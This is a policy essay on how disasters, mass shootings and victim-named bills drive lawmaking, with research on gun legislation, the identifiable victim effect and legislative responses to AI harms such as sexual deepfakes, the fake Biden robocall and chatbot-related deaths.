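Suppose an engineers' association drafted an inspection bill three years ago. The bill already has definitions, a cost estimate and a few sponsors, and its drafters have answered the obvious objections. One senator prefers to wait for the official investigation, which will take fourteen months. Waiting may well produce a better law, but by then the session will have ended and the legislature will be arguing about something else. The engineers' bill has the advantage because it is ready, whether or not it deals with what went wrong. The federal draft that became the Superfund law had the same advantage after Love Canal.

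A window can also close for reasons other than competing news. Legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem once they have passed something, even something minor, or may not want to spend more effort on it after trying and failing. An election can remove the people who cared. Public concern also fades. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two polls asked different questions, so the true decline was probably smaller.

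Interest can also run out after a legislature has acted. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. Healy and Malhotra note that the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008. The work was unfinished when Katrina hit.

### Introducing a bill and enacting one

Introducing a bill usually takes one willing legislator. Even if she expects it to fail, she gets a headline and can tell voters that she responded, and nobody has to pay for the bill unless it passes. A count of new bills is therefore a good measure of what legislators want to be seen doing, but it doesn't reliably predict what the law will require.

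In most American states, a bill must pass a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers, and then be signed by the governor. If it had a 70% chance at each of these five stages, and the stages were independent, its overall chance would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. That happens to be close to the actual rate for firearm bills, which is about one law for every six bills in Luca and colleagues' counts.

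If a disaster raises the chance at every stage to 80%, the bill's overall chance almost doubles, to 33%. But if a committee chair firmly opposes the bill and it has only a 10% chance of getting past him, its overall chance drops to 4%, even though every other stage has become easier. Public alarm helps a bill much less if it doesn't sway the person who can block the bill. This is why party control matters so much to what follows a mass shooting, and why the AI bills of 2026 are better evidence of attention to AI than of new laws to come.

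Sponsors often have to change a bill to win votes. In the dam example, rural members might agree to vote for inspections only if small private dams are exempt. The few owners of these dams know exactly what inspection would cost them and will lobby hard, while the more numerous people living downstream mostly don't know they are at risk. If small private dams are the most likely to fail, the exemption that gets the bill passed also makes it much less effective.

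### Why remedies don't fit the cause

People remember what they saw of a disaster, which may not include its cause. Suppose an earth dam above a school collapses, and investigators eventually blame a blocked spillway, the channel that carries floodwater safely past a dam. Anyone who drafts a bill before the investigators report has only the publicly known facts to work from, and may well propose extra inspections for earth dams above schools.

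The harm from that choice depends on how many other disasters resemble this one. Suppose that 5 of every 100 deaths from dam failures involve earth dams above schools, while 40 involve blocked spillways of all kinds. A law that halves the deaths in the first group prevents 2.5 deaths, while one that cuts deaths in the second by only a quarter prevents 10. But the law about schools is easier to defend in a debate, because its sponsor can point to the ruined school. The Groningen result suggests that some legislators might even believe the narrow danger is more likely.

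After September 11, federal spending also followed the last disaster. In the three years before the 2000 election, the government spent $1.59 per person on preparing for natural disasters, excluding firefighting grants. It spent $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election, which was less than a year before Hurricane Katrina. Including firefighting grants, most of which were related to terrorism, spending rose from $1.75 to $3.55. Healy and Malhotra think the shift of priorities towards terrorism explains the fall in non-firefighting spending. They also suggest that airline security may have received too much attention because passengers could see it every time they flew.

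Mismatches also arise when advocates attach an old proposal to a new event. The engineers in the dam example may have written their bill because they worried about cracks in concrete. After an earth dam collapses, they will present the same text as the answer. Few legislators will have time to check whether it fits, so the resulting law may have little to do with the disaster that made it possible.

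That isn't always bad. In January 2005 experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" because its levees were too weak, but large-scale action came only after Katrina. In 2006, after a campaign that invoked New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including $3 billion for levees in the valley. A hurricane in Louisiana was poor evidence about rivers in California, but the case for stronger levees didn't depend on it. One way to judge such a law is to ask whether its sponsors could have made the same case a week before the disaster. The sponsors of California's bonds could have. But nobody would have proposed special inspections for earth dams above schools until one collapsed.

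## Mass shootings and gun laws in the American states

Mass shootings are a better test of how events affect laws than Love Canal, because they happen several times a year in different states. Researchers can compare states that have just had one with states that haven't, whereas nobody can be sure what Congress would have done about waste sites without Love Canal. Mass shootings also cause a tiny share of gun deaths, so the size of the harm can't explain a large response.

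The comparison would mislead if shootings were more likely in states that were about to change their gun laws anyway. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that mass shootings are largely random after accounting for population. Luca and colleagues checked 32 economic, demographic and policy measures, and only unemployment was significantly linked to a higher chance of a shooting. A state's recent gun bills and laws did not predict shootings.

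### More bills after a shooting

Luca and colleagues counted incidents in which someone shot and killed at least four people, excluding gang and drug violence and most family killings. Their slides list 169 such shootings between 1989 and 2014, with 940 deaths. Those deaths were 0.11% of all gun deaths in that period, compared with the 0.13% given in their 2019 paper.

They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose a state has 20 firearm bills in the year before a shooting and 25 in the year after, while similar states without a shooting go from 20 to 22. Bills rise by 25% in the first state and 10% in the others. Dividing 1.25 by 1.10 gives about 1.14, so the shooting's estimated effect is an increase of about 14%.

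The researchers estimated that a mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in the average state. The standard error in their slides implies a range from about 1% to 33%, so the evidence that shootings lead to more bills is stronger than the evidence for how many more. Each additional death raised the number by about 2.3%. As a check, the researchers randomly assigned imaginary shootings to states and years without real ones 1,000 times, and found that these had no effect.

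The method can't detect a national reaction. If the 2012 massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut prompted bills in all fifty states, the comparison would treat most of them as part of a general trend. The total effect of mass shootings may therefore be larger than 15%.

News coverage may explain some of the increase. An extra hour of gun-related stories on the main evening news after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills. But deadlier shootings also get more coverage, and 169 shootings are too few to separate the effect of coverage from that of the death toll, as Eisensee and Strömberg did with thousands of natural disasters.

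Luca and colleagues also estimated that about 125 people would have to die in ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. This ratio is very imprecise because it depends on dividing by the estimated effect of ordinary homicides. In their slides, that effect is almost zero, with a standard error more than four times as large as the estimate, so small changes in the data can alter the ratio enormously. The ratio would be about 14 if the effect were at the top of its plausible range, and would have no upper limit as the effect approached zero. An earlier draft put the ratio at 66, according to Quartz's *Harvard researchers uncover what happens with US gun laws after mass shootings*. Legislators probably do respond far more to a death in a mass shooting, but the figure of 125 is too uncertain to treat as a measurement.

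### Which party controls the legislature

What happened next depended on which party was in power. These are the estimates in the 2019 paper for the year after a mass shooting:

| | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | +48% | +11% (not significant) |
| Firearm laws enacted | +32% | +7% (not significant) |
| Laws that loosened gun restrictions | +115% | fewer (not significant) |
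| Laws that tightened gun restrictions | no significant change | no significant change |

The published version differs little. *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the 2020 journal article, reports increases of 50% in Republican bills and 120% in laws that loosen gun restrictions. The early draft that Quartz covered put the increase in such laws at 75%.

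The researchers paid eight people who didn't know the study's purpose to classify 3,199 gun laws as tightening, loosening, both, neutral or unclear, based on short summaries. Two people classified each law, and they agreed on only 52%. The analysis of direction uses the 37% of laws that both readers called tightening or both called loosening. These labels matched the researchers' own reading more than 90% of the time, so they are fairly reliable. But the analysis leaves out most of the laws, and it counts a minor change the same as a major one.

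The 115% estimate is also imprecise, since the standard error in the slides is compatible with anything from about 34% to 270%. On average, a state passed only about one law a year that both readers classified the same way, as tightening or loosening, so doubling the number of loosening laws meant at most about one extra law.

The results also leave open whether shootings sometimes lead to stricter laws. By the same calculation, the number of tightening laws under Democrats could have risen by as much as a third without the study detecting it. After shootings that killed ten or more people, tightening laws increased significantly under both parties, though that finding relies on only 11 cases. In 2018, after the study ended, a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Three weeks later, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21.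 The following year it allowed teachers to carry guns in schools.

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same fear. Poliquin (2022), one of the three researchers who counted the bills, notes that gun sales often surge after mass shootings, partly because people fear becoming victims. Republican politicians tend to blame the individual shooter and argue that armed citizens could stop him, while Democrats look more to social causes and access to guns. A shooting gives each party an occasion to propose what it already favoured. During the study period, supporters of gun rights were better organised and more likely to write letters or give money.

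That advantage may have shrunk. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control organisation, counted 42 state laws in 2020 that tightened gun control and 14 that loosened it. These totals don't show how many of the laws were due to shootings, but they are a reason not to assume that the pattern before 2015 still holds.

### How legislators vote

More bills could mean that shootings change legislators' minds. Chen and Kappelman (2026) tested this in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* by looking at votes. They used the Giffords Law Center's ratings of whether each of about 15,000 state bills would strengthen or weaken gun control. From votes on those bills between 2011 and 2022, they gave 14,585 legislators a yearly score for how much each supported restrictions compared with other legislators.

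They then used difference-in-differences to test whether a legislator's score changed after a mass shooting in her district. Across 53 shootings and 90 affected legislators, the average change was close to zero, with a 95% range of −0.14 to +0.21 standard deviations (one standard deviation is a typical difference between legislators). The result was much the same for each party, for school shootings and for shootings that killed nine or more. The affected districts didn't tend to elect new legislators with different positions either.

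Press reports had suggested otherwise. After Sandy Hook, two local Republicans, John McKinney and Mitch Bolinsky, supported what people then called the nation's toughest gun-control law. Chen and Kappelman couldn't assess Bolinsky, who was new to the legislature. McKinney's score moved a long way towards gun control, but shifts that large were about as common among legislators with no shooting in their districts. Nearly all of his change already appears in his 2012 score, and the shooting happened on 14 December that year, so it can't explain much of the change.

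Party pressure may help keep votes stable. Chen and Kappelman interviewed five California legislators who had represented districts with mass shootings. One, a Republican, recalled party leaders warning that each tweet about gun control would cost $1 million in the next election. The researchers couldn't confirm the threat, but the legislator posted nothing about any gun policy proposal for 181 days after the shooting.

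The scores depend on comparisons between legislators voting in the same state, so they would probably miss the effect of a shooting that moved a whole legislature equally. They also measure only votes. A legislator who had always supported gun control could respond to a shooting by writing a bill and pressing colleagues to hear it without changing her score.

The two studies would be easier to reconcile if shootings led legislatures to vote on more gun bills without changing how members vote. For example, a legislature with 60 members who favour looser gun laws and 40 who oppose them might vote on one bill to loosen restrictions in an ordinary year and pass it 60–40. After a shooting, it might vote on two such bills and pass both 60–40. The existing majority would have passed twice as many loosening laws, although nobody had changed sides. This explanation is an inference, because the studies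 cover different years and measure different things.

### Public opinion

Voters don't seem to change their positions much either. Baxter-King (2024), in *The Effect of Real-World Events on Political Attitudes and Preference Intensity*, combined nearly 500,000 interviews with the locations of ten mass shootings between 2019 and 2021. Among people within ten miles of a shooting, support for gun control over the next 20 weeks was 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a difference that could be due to chance. The data rule out a rise of more than about 1 point. Support did not clearly change nationally, and there was no sign that Democrats and Republicans had moved in opposite directions.

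People may still come to care more about an issue without changing sides. Baxter-King asked people to choose between packages of policies, to measure how much weight they gave to guns. After shootings in El Paso and Dayton on consecutive days in August 2019, people across the country were about four percentage points more likely to choose the package with their preferred gun policy. The other shootings studied had no such effect, and even the El Paso and Dayton shootings did not change how people planned to vote for president.

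School shootings may affect public opinion differently from other mass shootings. In Frey and Kirk's *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, which uses national surveys from 1987 to 2018, mass shootings generally raised support for stricter gun permits only among Democrats. School shootings raised support for gun legislation among Republicans too. Baxter-King's results don't contradict this, because no mass shooting occurred at a school in the period he studied. But Chen and Kappelman found no change in legislators' votes after school shootings, so even broad public support may not be enough to change how legislators vote.

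Large majorities often support particular gun measures before a shooting happens. In a 2022 Gallup poll that Chen and Kappelman cite, 92% of adults, including 90% of Republicans, favoured background checks on all gun sales. Voter opposition is therefore unlikely to be what blocks such a law. This prior support also bears on whether laws passed after a shooting are democratically legitimate. Voters don't punish inaction very heavily, either. Yousaf found that a mass shooting reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happened. If those votes all went to the Democrat, a Republican who would have won by ten points would still win by more than six.

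### The federal act of 2022 and gun laws abroad

In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after a massacre at a grocery store in Buffalo, New York. Poliquin wrote at the time that a major federal law would probably need the votes of at least ten Republican senators, many of whose constituents opposed gun control. A month later, 15 Republican senators voted for the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, the most significant federal gun law in almost thirty years.

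The act added checks for buyers under 21, barred more people convicted of domestic violence from having guns, and paid for mental health services and state crisis programmes. It did not ban assault weapons or require background checks on all sales. Uvalde seems to have opened a policy window, but only for measures that enough Republicans could accept. Their votes may therefore reflect the bill's limits more than any change in their views.

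Other countries have tightened their laws faster and further. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed within 12 days to ban most semi-automatic rifles, and the federal government then bought back hundreds of thousands of guns. New Zealand's parliament voted 119–1 to ban most semi-automatic weapons less than four weeks after an attacker killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. After the attack on a Jewish celebration at Bondi Beach in December 2025, the state of New South Wales took less than a month to limit how many guns most owners could have.

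A conservative government led Australia's response in 1996 and took a position that American conservatives usually oppose. New Zealand's main parties agreed, so a shooting there didn't strengthen two opposing campaigns at once. Disagreement between parties may explain more of the contrast with the United States than differences in how much people fear shootings. But the countries also differ in their constitutions, gun lobbies and number of gun owners, and three deliberately chosen cases can't separate these causes.

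### Deadlock or overreaction

Luca and colleagues suggest that a shooting may break a deadlock and need not cause an overreaction. The federal act of 2022 fits this fairly well, since many of its supporters had spent years trying to pass gun legislation.

The explanation based on deadlock fits the state results less well. A party that controls both chambers of a legislature is not usually deadlocked, yet the clearest increase in laws came under Republican control. Deadlock should be more common where each party controlled one chamber, but the slides show no significant change in either direction in those states, though the estimates are imprecise. In Republican states, a shooting may simply have moved gun bills up a crowded agenda.

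Whether those laws were an overreaction depends on how they affected gun deaths overall. Luca and colleagues tried to measure this effect using the random timing of mass shootings, but there were too few shootings for a reliable estimate.

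## Laws named after victims

Most killings of a single person lead to no bill. The few that do usually involve a child victim and a family that campaigns, and American legislators often name the bill after the victim. This practice became common in the 1990s. Sheppard, Moshirnia and Sullivan (2022) note in *Do Law Titles Affect Their Favorability and Memorability?* that titles designed to win support, including victims' names, are common in Congress but rare in other countries.

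### Megan Kanka, Amber Hagerman and James Brady

In July 1994 a neighbour in New Jersey abducted and murdered Megan Kanka, who was seven. He had two earlier convictions for sexual offences, which her parents had not known about. They campaigned for a law requiring the police to warn people about sex offenders living nearby, and New Jersey had one by the end of October. Congress passed a federal Megan's Law in May 1996. An earlier federal law, named after Jacob Wetterling, a missing boy, had made states register sex offenders and allowed the police to tell the public about them, and Megan's Law required them to do so.

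The public likes the policy, but there is little sign that it works. *What's in a Name?* (Fanarraga, 2020) cites a 2005 review by Welchans that found no evidence of fewer repeat sexual assaults where the law applied. The law could still have caused a modest fall, which would be hard to detect because the police never hear about many assaults. But warnings can only protect people from convicted offenders. According to UTEP's *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (2026), critics also say sex offender registries increase homelessness and reoffending. The Adam Walsh Act, named after another murdered boy, sorts offenders into tiers by the seriousness of their crimes. In a study that Fanarraga describes, offenders in the top tier were not significantly more likely to reoffend than those in the tier below, and in Florida they were less likely to.

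Amber Hagerman was nine when someone abducted and killed her in Arlington, Texas, in January 1996. Later that year, local broadcasters and police began issuing emergency bulletins about abducted children, which they called AMBER alerts. Other places copied the scheme, and Congress set up national coordination in 2003. In a 2008 article on these alerts, Timothy Griffin and Monica Miller used the phrase "crime control theater" for measures that look like a response to a crime but do little to prevent it. They objected mainly that a stranger who abducts a child in order to kill her usually does so within hours, often before the police can issue an alert. The children who come home after an alert have mostly been with a parent or someone else they know, and may not have been in mortal danger. If so, alerts rarely prevent the kind of crime that inspired them, though returning a child to the right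 parent is still worthwhile.

A famous victim doesn't guarantee a quick law. James Brady, President Reagan's press secretary, was badly wounded in the attempt on Reagan's life in March 1981. The Brady Act, which required background checks and a waiting period for handgun sales by licensed dealers, took effect almost thirteen years later. Fanarraga reports that Ludwig and Cook linked the act to fewer gun suicides among people aged 55 or over, but not to fewer homicides. Any benefit was therefore mostly in preventing suicides, which had little in common with the shooting of Brady.

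### The identifiable victim effect

In 1987, Americans sent more than $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen down a well in Texas. Safer roads would save far more children, but campaigners struggle to raise support for them. Psychologists call this apparent preference for one known person over many anonymous people the identifiable victim effect.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested it by paying people on a university campus $5 for an unrelated survey and then handing them a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger. Others gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. The average donations were:

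| | Rokia | Statistics | Rokia and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (121 people) | $2.83 | $1.17 | – |
| First experiment, after a lesson on the effect | $1.36 | $1.26 | – |
| Third experiment (159 people) | $2.38 | $1.14 | $1.43 |

In the lesson, people learned that specific victims usually attract more help than statistics do. This narrowed the gap between donations to Rokia and donations to the anonymous victims, but only because people gave less to Rokia. Adding statistics to her story also reduced donations to her. In another experiment, people gave less to Rokia after doing arithmetic than after answering questions about their feelings. The same exercises made no clear difference to donations for the anonymous victims.

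Small and colleagues took this as evidence that people feel sympathy for a specific person and that calculation weakens that sympathy. They also described a second possible cause, that people respond to the proportion of a group they can save, so ten deaths in a village of 200 seem worse than ten in a country of millions. Rokia is a group of one, so a donor can feel that they have helped the whole group.

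An earlier experiment suggests that proportion isn't the whole explanation. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, asked people to help pay for a needy family's house. Some read that the charity had already selected the family, and others that it would select one later. People gave more when the family had already been selected, even though nobody learned which family it was. The same researchers later found that people were also angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones, and punished them more. After a child's murder, campaigners can usually point to a culprit as well as a victim.

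### Failed replications

The effect looks much smaller in the wider research. Lee and Feeley's *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05. If half the people in an experiment donated, that correlation would mean that about 52.5% of those who saw an identified victim gave money, compared with 47.5% of those who didn't. The effect was more reliable when the appeal asked for money and showed a photograph of a single poor child who was not to blame for her situation.

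Rokia fits that description, so the effect should be easier to find in her case. But when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the test with somewhat different methods, they found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* reports that identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations, and 0.3% at most. In the first of the original experiments, it had explained about 6%.

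Maier and his co-authors also reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data, allowing for publication bias, and the average effect almost vanished. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects to their method of averaging several statistical models, some of which assume no effect. If a model that estimates an effect of 0.05 gets a tenth of the weight and models that assume no effect get the rest, the average is 0.005. An estimate near zero may therefore partly reflect the weights. The objection doesn't explain why the largest studies in the data, one of which had more than 12,000 participants, also found almost no effect.

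A photograph and a first name probably do little, on average, to make strangers give more money, so it would be a mistake to explain Megan's Law by the donations to Rokia. But the donation experiments compare one kind of appeal with another, while a legislator can hear a story about a bill that she would otherwise know only as legal text.

### Experiments on named bills

Sheppard and colleagues showed 524 American adults the same laws titled with an acronym, a victim's name, a sponsor's name or a plain description. Left-leaning participants gave similar ratings whatever the title. Right-leaning participants rated a conservative law at about nine out of ten with an acronym and six with a victim's name, but the title made no difference to their ratings of a liberal law or a nonpartisan one. The effect may be a fluke, since it appeared for only one law and in one half of the sample, but the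 experiment gives no support to the idea that a victim's name alone wins support for a law.

Socia (2022), in *Driving Public Support*, found that naming a bill after a victim increased strong support for it. He asked 1,000 American adults about a bill against using a phone while driving. One version mentioned recent high-profile accidents, and eight others were named after a pedestrian killed by a driver who was checking email. The odds of strong support were 1.61 times as high for the named versions. Since half of all participants strongly supported the bill, that works out to about 51% for the named versions and 39% for the unnamed one.

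The increase came mainly from three of the eight named versions: "Latisha's Law" named after a girl, "Latisha's Law" named after a woman, and "DeShawn's Law" named after a boy. Socia had expected a white girl's name to win the most support. He suggests that the Black Lives Matter protests, under way during his August 2020 survey, may explain why it didn't. Each named version also included a short account of the death, so the account alone could have produced the difference.

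*The power of victim narrative* (2026), by the psychologist Krystia Reed and colleagues, separated the effect of a victim's name on support for a bill from the effect of the victim's story. Petrova (2026) describes the experiments in *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims*. In the first, 112 students read a bill to limit solitary confinement for young offenders. Everyone who read about Rosemary, a teenager who killed herself after six weeks in solitary confinement, approved of the bill, compared with about three-quarters of the rest. In the second, 194 adults read a bill requiring people on parole to wear drug and alcohol monitors. A story about a teenager killed by an intoxicated driver raised approval from about 60% to nearly 80%. The third experiment, with 365 students, varied the name and the story independently. The story raised support, but the name made no significant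 difference.

Critics may be too quick to call this manipulation. Some students who read the plain bill about solitary confinement opposed it because they thought it promoted solitary confinement, but nobody who read Rosemary's story made that mistake. The story was also readers' only evidence that the problem existed. A better test of bias would give a second group the number of young people who harm themselves in solitary confinement, and check whether the story raised support more than the number did. Both bills had majority approval without a story, so a story would not have changed the result of either vote.

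Since 2019, the South Carolina Senate has barred its members from naming bills after people or animals, to keep emotion out of policymaking. If Reed and colleagues are right, the ban will achieve little, because a sponsor can still tell the victim's story in debate.

### What a family can do

A bereaved family can do much more for a bill than a paragraph in a survey can, because parents can testify, call the committee chair, and come back the next year if the bill fails. They also give reporters somebody to interview each time the bill moves forward. A chair can usually let a bill die without explaining why, but that is harder when the parents are in the room.

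Voting against the bill can also look like voting against the child. Socia quotes the scholar Wood, who wrote that legislators who questioned Megan's Law would have seemed "in league with predatory pedophiles". Legislators can feel this pressure even if names don't sway voters, as long as they believe names do. Many people involved in federal lawmaking seem to believe it. Sheppard and colleagues cite interviews by Brian Christopher Jones in which a majority thought a bill's title could affect whether it became law. A lopsided vote for a named bill is therefore weak evidence that legislators thought the bill was good.

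Legislators also use victims' families. Fanarraga studied the federal laws named after victims and tested three explanations for them: that they honour the victim, that they are empty gestures, or that politicians use the victim to pass something they already wanted. She concluded that the last explanation fitted most of the laws. Socia reports that Fanarraga found over half of them had first failed as bills without a victim's name. This suggests that names help but doesn't prove it, because many bills fail several times before they pass, and a study of enacted laws leaves out the named bills that failed.

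### Bad drafts and real gaps

In July 2011, a Florida jury acquitted Casey Anthony of murdering her two-year-old daughter, Caylee, whose disappearance she had not reported for a month. A week later, *Laws Named After Victims* (Welty, 2011) reported that legislators in many states had introduced versions of "Caylee's Law", which would make it a crime not to report a child's death within one hour or a disappearance within 24 hours. Welty cites law professor Ilya Somin's objection that if a baby died in the night, the hour could run out before the parents found out in the morning. The bills threatened innocent parents with prosecution, and they seem unlikely to have deterred a parent who had killed a child and already risked a murder charge.

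A named law can also fail because nobody has prepared to carry it out. Tennessee's Amelia's Law, which deals with monitoring devices for people on parole, passed unanimously. ScienceBlog reports that a year later the state still wasn't enforcing it because it didn't have the devices.

Critics also object to the choice of victims. Kulig and Cullen's *Where is Latisha's Law?* (2017) examined state and federal laws named after crime victims and found that 86.3% honoured white people, although around half of American murder victims are Black. If legislators learn about gaps in the law mainly from famous cases, they will tend to miss gaps that harm people the news ignores.

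But some families do find a real gap in the law. In 1998, a portable crib collapsed and strangled sixteen-month-old Danny Keysar at his childcare facility. The manufacturer had recalled that model five years earlier, but his caregivers didn't know. His parents campaigned for a decade, and a 2008 federal law named after him required manufacturers of products such as cribs to include registration cards so they could contact buyers about a recall.

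Danny's death and Caylee's were both single cases, but Danny's was much better evidence of a wider problem. A recall that fails to reach one childcare facility has probably failed to reach others, and the same weakness affects every recalled product. Caylee's case is little evidence about other parents, because it is extremely unusual for a parent to hide a child's death for a month. The Keysars' argument would have been just as good with a different victim, or with a survey showing how few owners hear about recalls, but it might not have led to a law without a family to keep making it.

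Socia also mentions the arguments that a victim's name may comfort the family and may help people remember what the law requires. New Hampshire, for example, requires drivers to clear snow and ice off their cars, and they are more likely to have heard of this law as "Jessica's Law" than as section 265:79-b of the state's statutes.

### Risks with nobody to name

Small and Loewenstein quote a contrast that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in 1968. If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, strangers will flood the post office with small donations. But if a hospital deteriorates for lack of a sales tax, and slightly more patients die as a result, few people will shed a tear or donate.

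The patients who die in Schelling's hospital are real people, but they are statistical victims because nobody can tell which of them would have lived in a better hospital. Arsenic in drinking water also has statistical victims. If a stricter limit would prevent 20 cancers a year in a state with thousands of cases, no family can know whether its case is one of the 20. The families therefore have no particular reason to campaign about water, and reporters can't identify a victim to interview.

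When the government prevents a disaster, there are no victims, and nobody learns whose lives were saved. The family of someone who drowns behind a bad flood wall may campaign for years, but the people protected by a good one don't organize in support of it. This gives politicians a reason to prefer relief to preparedness, in addition to the votes that relief brings.

The two kinds of AI risk differ in the same way. Parents have gone to legislators about sexual deepfakes and about children who died after talking to chatbots. A legislator who worries about a severe loss of control can invite researchers to testify, but not a bereaved family. Campaigners could tell a victim's story, which seems to matter more than the name, but they would have to invent the victim, and opponents could dismiss the story as science fiction. Participants in Reed's experiments had no reason to think that Rosemary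 was invented, so their reactions don't show how people would respond to a victim they knew was fictional.

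## Deepfakes, fake calls and chatbot deaths: the AI harms that moved legislators

Since 2023, legislators have faced several new AI harms, only some of which had victims who could testify or whom reporters could name. If fear and publicity shape lawmaking as psychologists and political scientists describe, legislators should have responded differently to the harms with such victims than to those without.

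### Three predictions

The predictions in this table are original inferences from the mechanisms, not taken from a published study. Most of the outcomes were already known when the predictions were made, so wrong predictions are more informative than correct ones, which only weakly support the mechanisms.

| | Sexual deepfake of a named person | AI-aided attack with no named victim | Loss of control before any event |
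|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | First bill within weeks | Hearings within weeks, bills later if at all | No particular timing |
| Number of bills | Many, in most states | Few | Few |
| Content | A wider criminal offence, a duty to remove images, a right to sue | Reporting of attacks, money for defence | Disclosure and testing by developers |
| Chance of enactment | High, with lopsided votes | Low | Low |
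| What would refute it | Fewer than half the states act within three years, or votes split by party | A new law aimed at the attack within a year | Legislatures pass binding safety laws anyway |

The harms in the first column moved legislators because they were easy to call to mind (availability), provoked more anger than dread, and had victims who could help a bill advance. A reporter can explain a faked nude of a schoolgirl in one sentence, and the girl or her parents can describe it to a committee. An attack on company servers is more frightening in principle, but it produces no footage, and the companies often prefer to keep it quiet.

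California's recent laws already cast doubt on the third column. In 2025, the state passed a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models two weeks before its first law on chatbots.

Probability neglect implies that a legislature's response should depend little on how common the harm is. That is hard to test because nobody has good figures on how common AI harms are. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that public databases of AI incidents mostly collect press reports, so a rise in the count can mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested. They give an example of how easily such a count can be taken as fact. A blog post from one database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim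 to a "study".

### How long each response took

The days in this table run from when the public learned of an event, which could be months after it happened.

| Event | Public from | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| School deepfakes in New Jersey | Early November 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act signed, 19 May 2025 | About 560 |
| Fake Biden phone call | 21 January 2024 | Federal ruling, 8 February 2024 | 18 |
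| Taylor Swift deepfakes | Late January 2024 | Senate passes DEFIANCE Act, 23 July 2024 | About 180 |
| South Korean deepfake groups | Late August 2024 | National Assembly passes law, 26 September 2024 | About 30 |
| Death of Sewell Setzer | Late October 2024 | California signs SB 243, 13 October 2025 | About 355 |
| Death of Adam Raine | 26 August 2025 | California signs Adam's Law, 10 September 2026 | 380 |
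| AI-run espionage campaign | 13 November 2025 | No clear statute | – |
| Grok deepfakes | Around New Year 2026 | Senate passes new DEFIANCE Act, 13 January 2026 | About 14 |

The three fastest responses needed the fewest steps. One came from an agency, one from a single-chamber parliament, and one from one chamber of Congress, which voted on a bill that was already written. The American laws that needed two chambers and a signature all took nearly a year or longer. Speed seems to depend at least as much on procedure as on how shocking the event was.

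### The fake Biden call

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices were "artificial" under a 1991 law that already required callers to get consent before using artificial voices.

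No legislator had to vote, and the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls two months before the call. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million, but in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state criminal charges.

The call imitated Biden, but the people it deceived were anonymous voters, so it lacked the kind of sympathetic victim who usually drives a named law. Officials still acted within weeks, which suggests that an available remedy can make up for the lack of such a victim. State legislatures also took up the subject. Recording Law's *DEFIANCE Act*, a page on a legal information site, counts 28 states with rules on political deepfakes by January 2026, though it doesn't separate laws prompted by the call from those already under way.

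### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In the autumn of 2023, boys at schools in New Jersey and Texas used AI to make fake nude images of their classmates. Two of the girls targeted, Francesca Mani and Elliston Berry, were 14. Both later campaigned for a federal law.

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, first introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, according to The 19th (2025). That was more than seven months after the New Jersey case became news, so the prediction of a bill within weeks was wrong here. The prediction of a lopsided vote was much more accurate, since the Senate passed the bill twice without a recorded objection and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025.

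The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or made with AI. Social media companies must remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. *Trump Signs Law Expanding Tech Platform Requirements and FTC Enforcement* (2025) explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*, quoted Cruz crediting Berry and Mani by name.

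The Washington Post reported that Republican support strengthened after Melania Trump and Cruz met with victims in March 2025. One speaker was Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina legislator whose teenage son had died by suicide after someone blackmailed him over real intimate images. That case did not involve AI. Campaigners had wanted a federal law against sharing such images for years, and the deepfakes helped them get one that protects many people whom AI has never harmed. Hurricane Katrina helped California's flood bonds in the same way.

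The bill had wide support, but Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told K-12 Dive that it had "dangerous implications" for lawful speech and privacy. A company with 48 hours to decide may find it safer to delete a lawful image than to investigate a complaint. Leodex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law* dates the first conviction under the act to April 2026.

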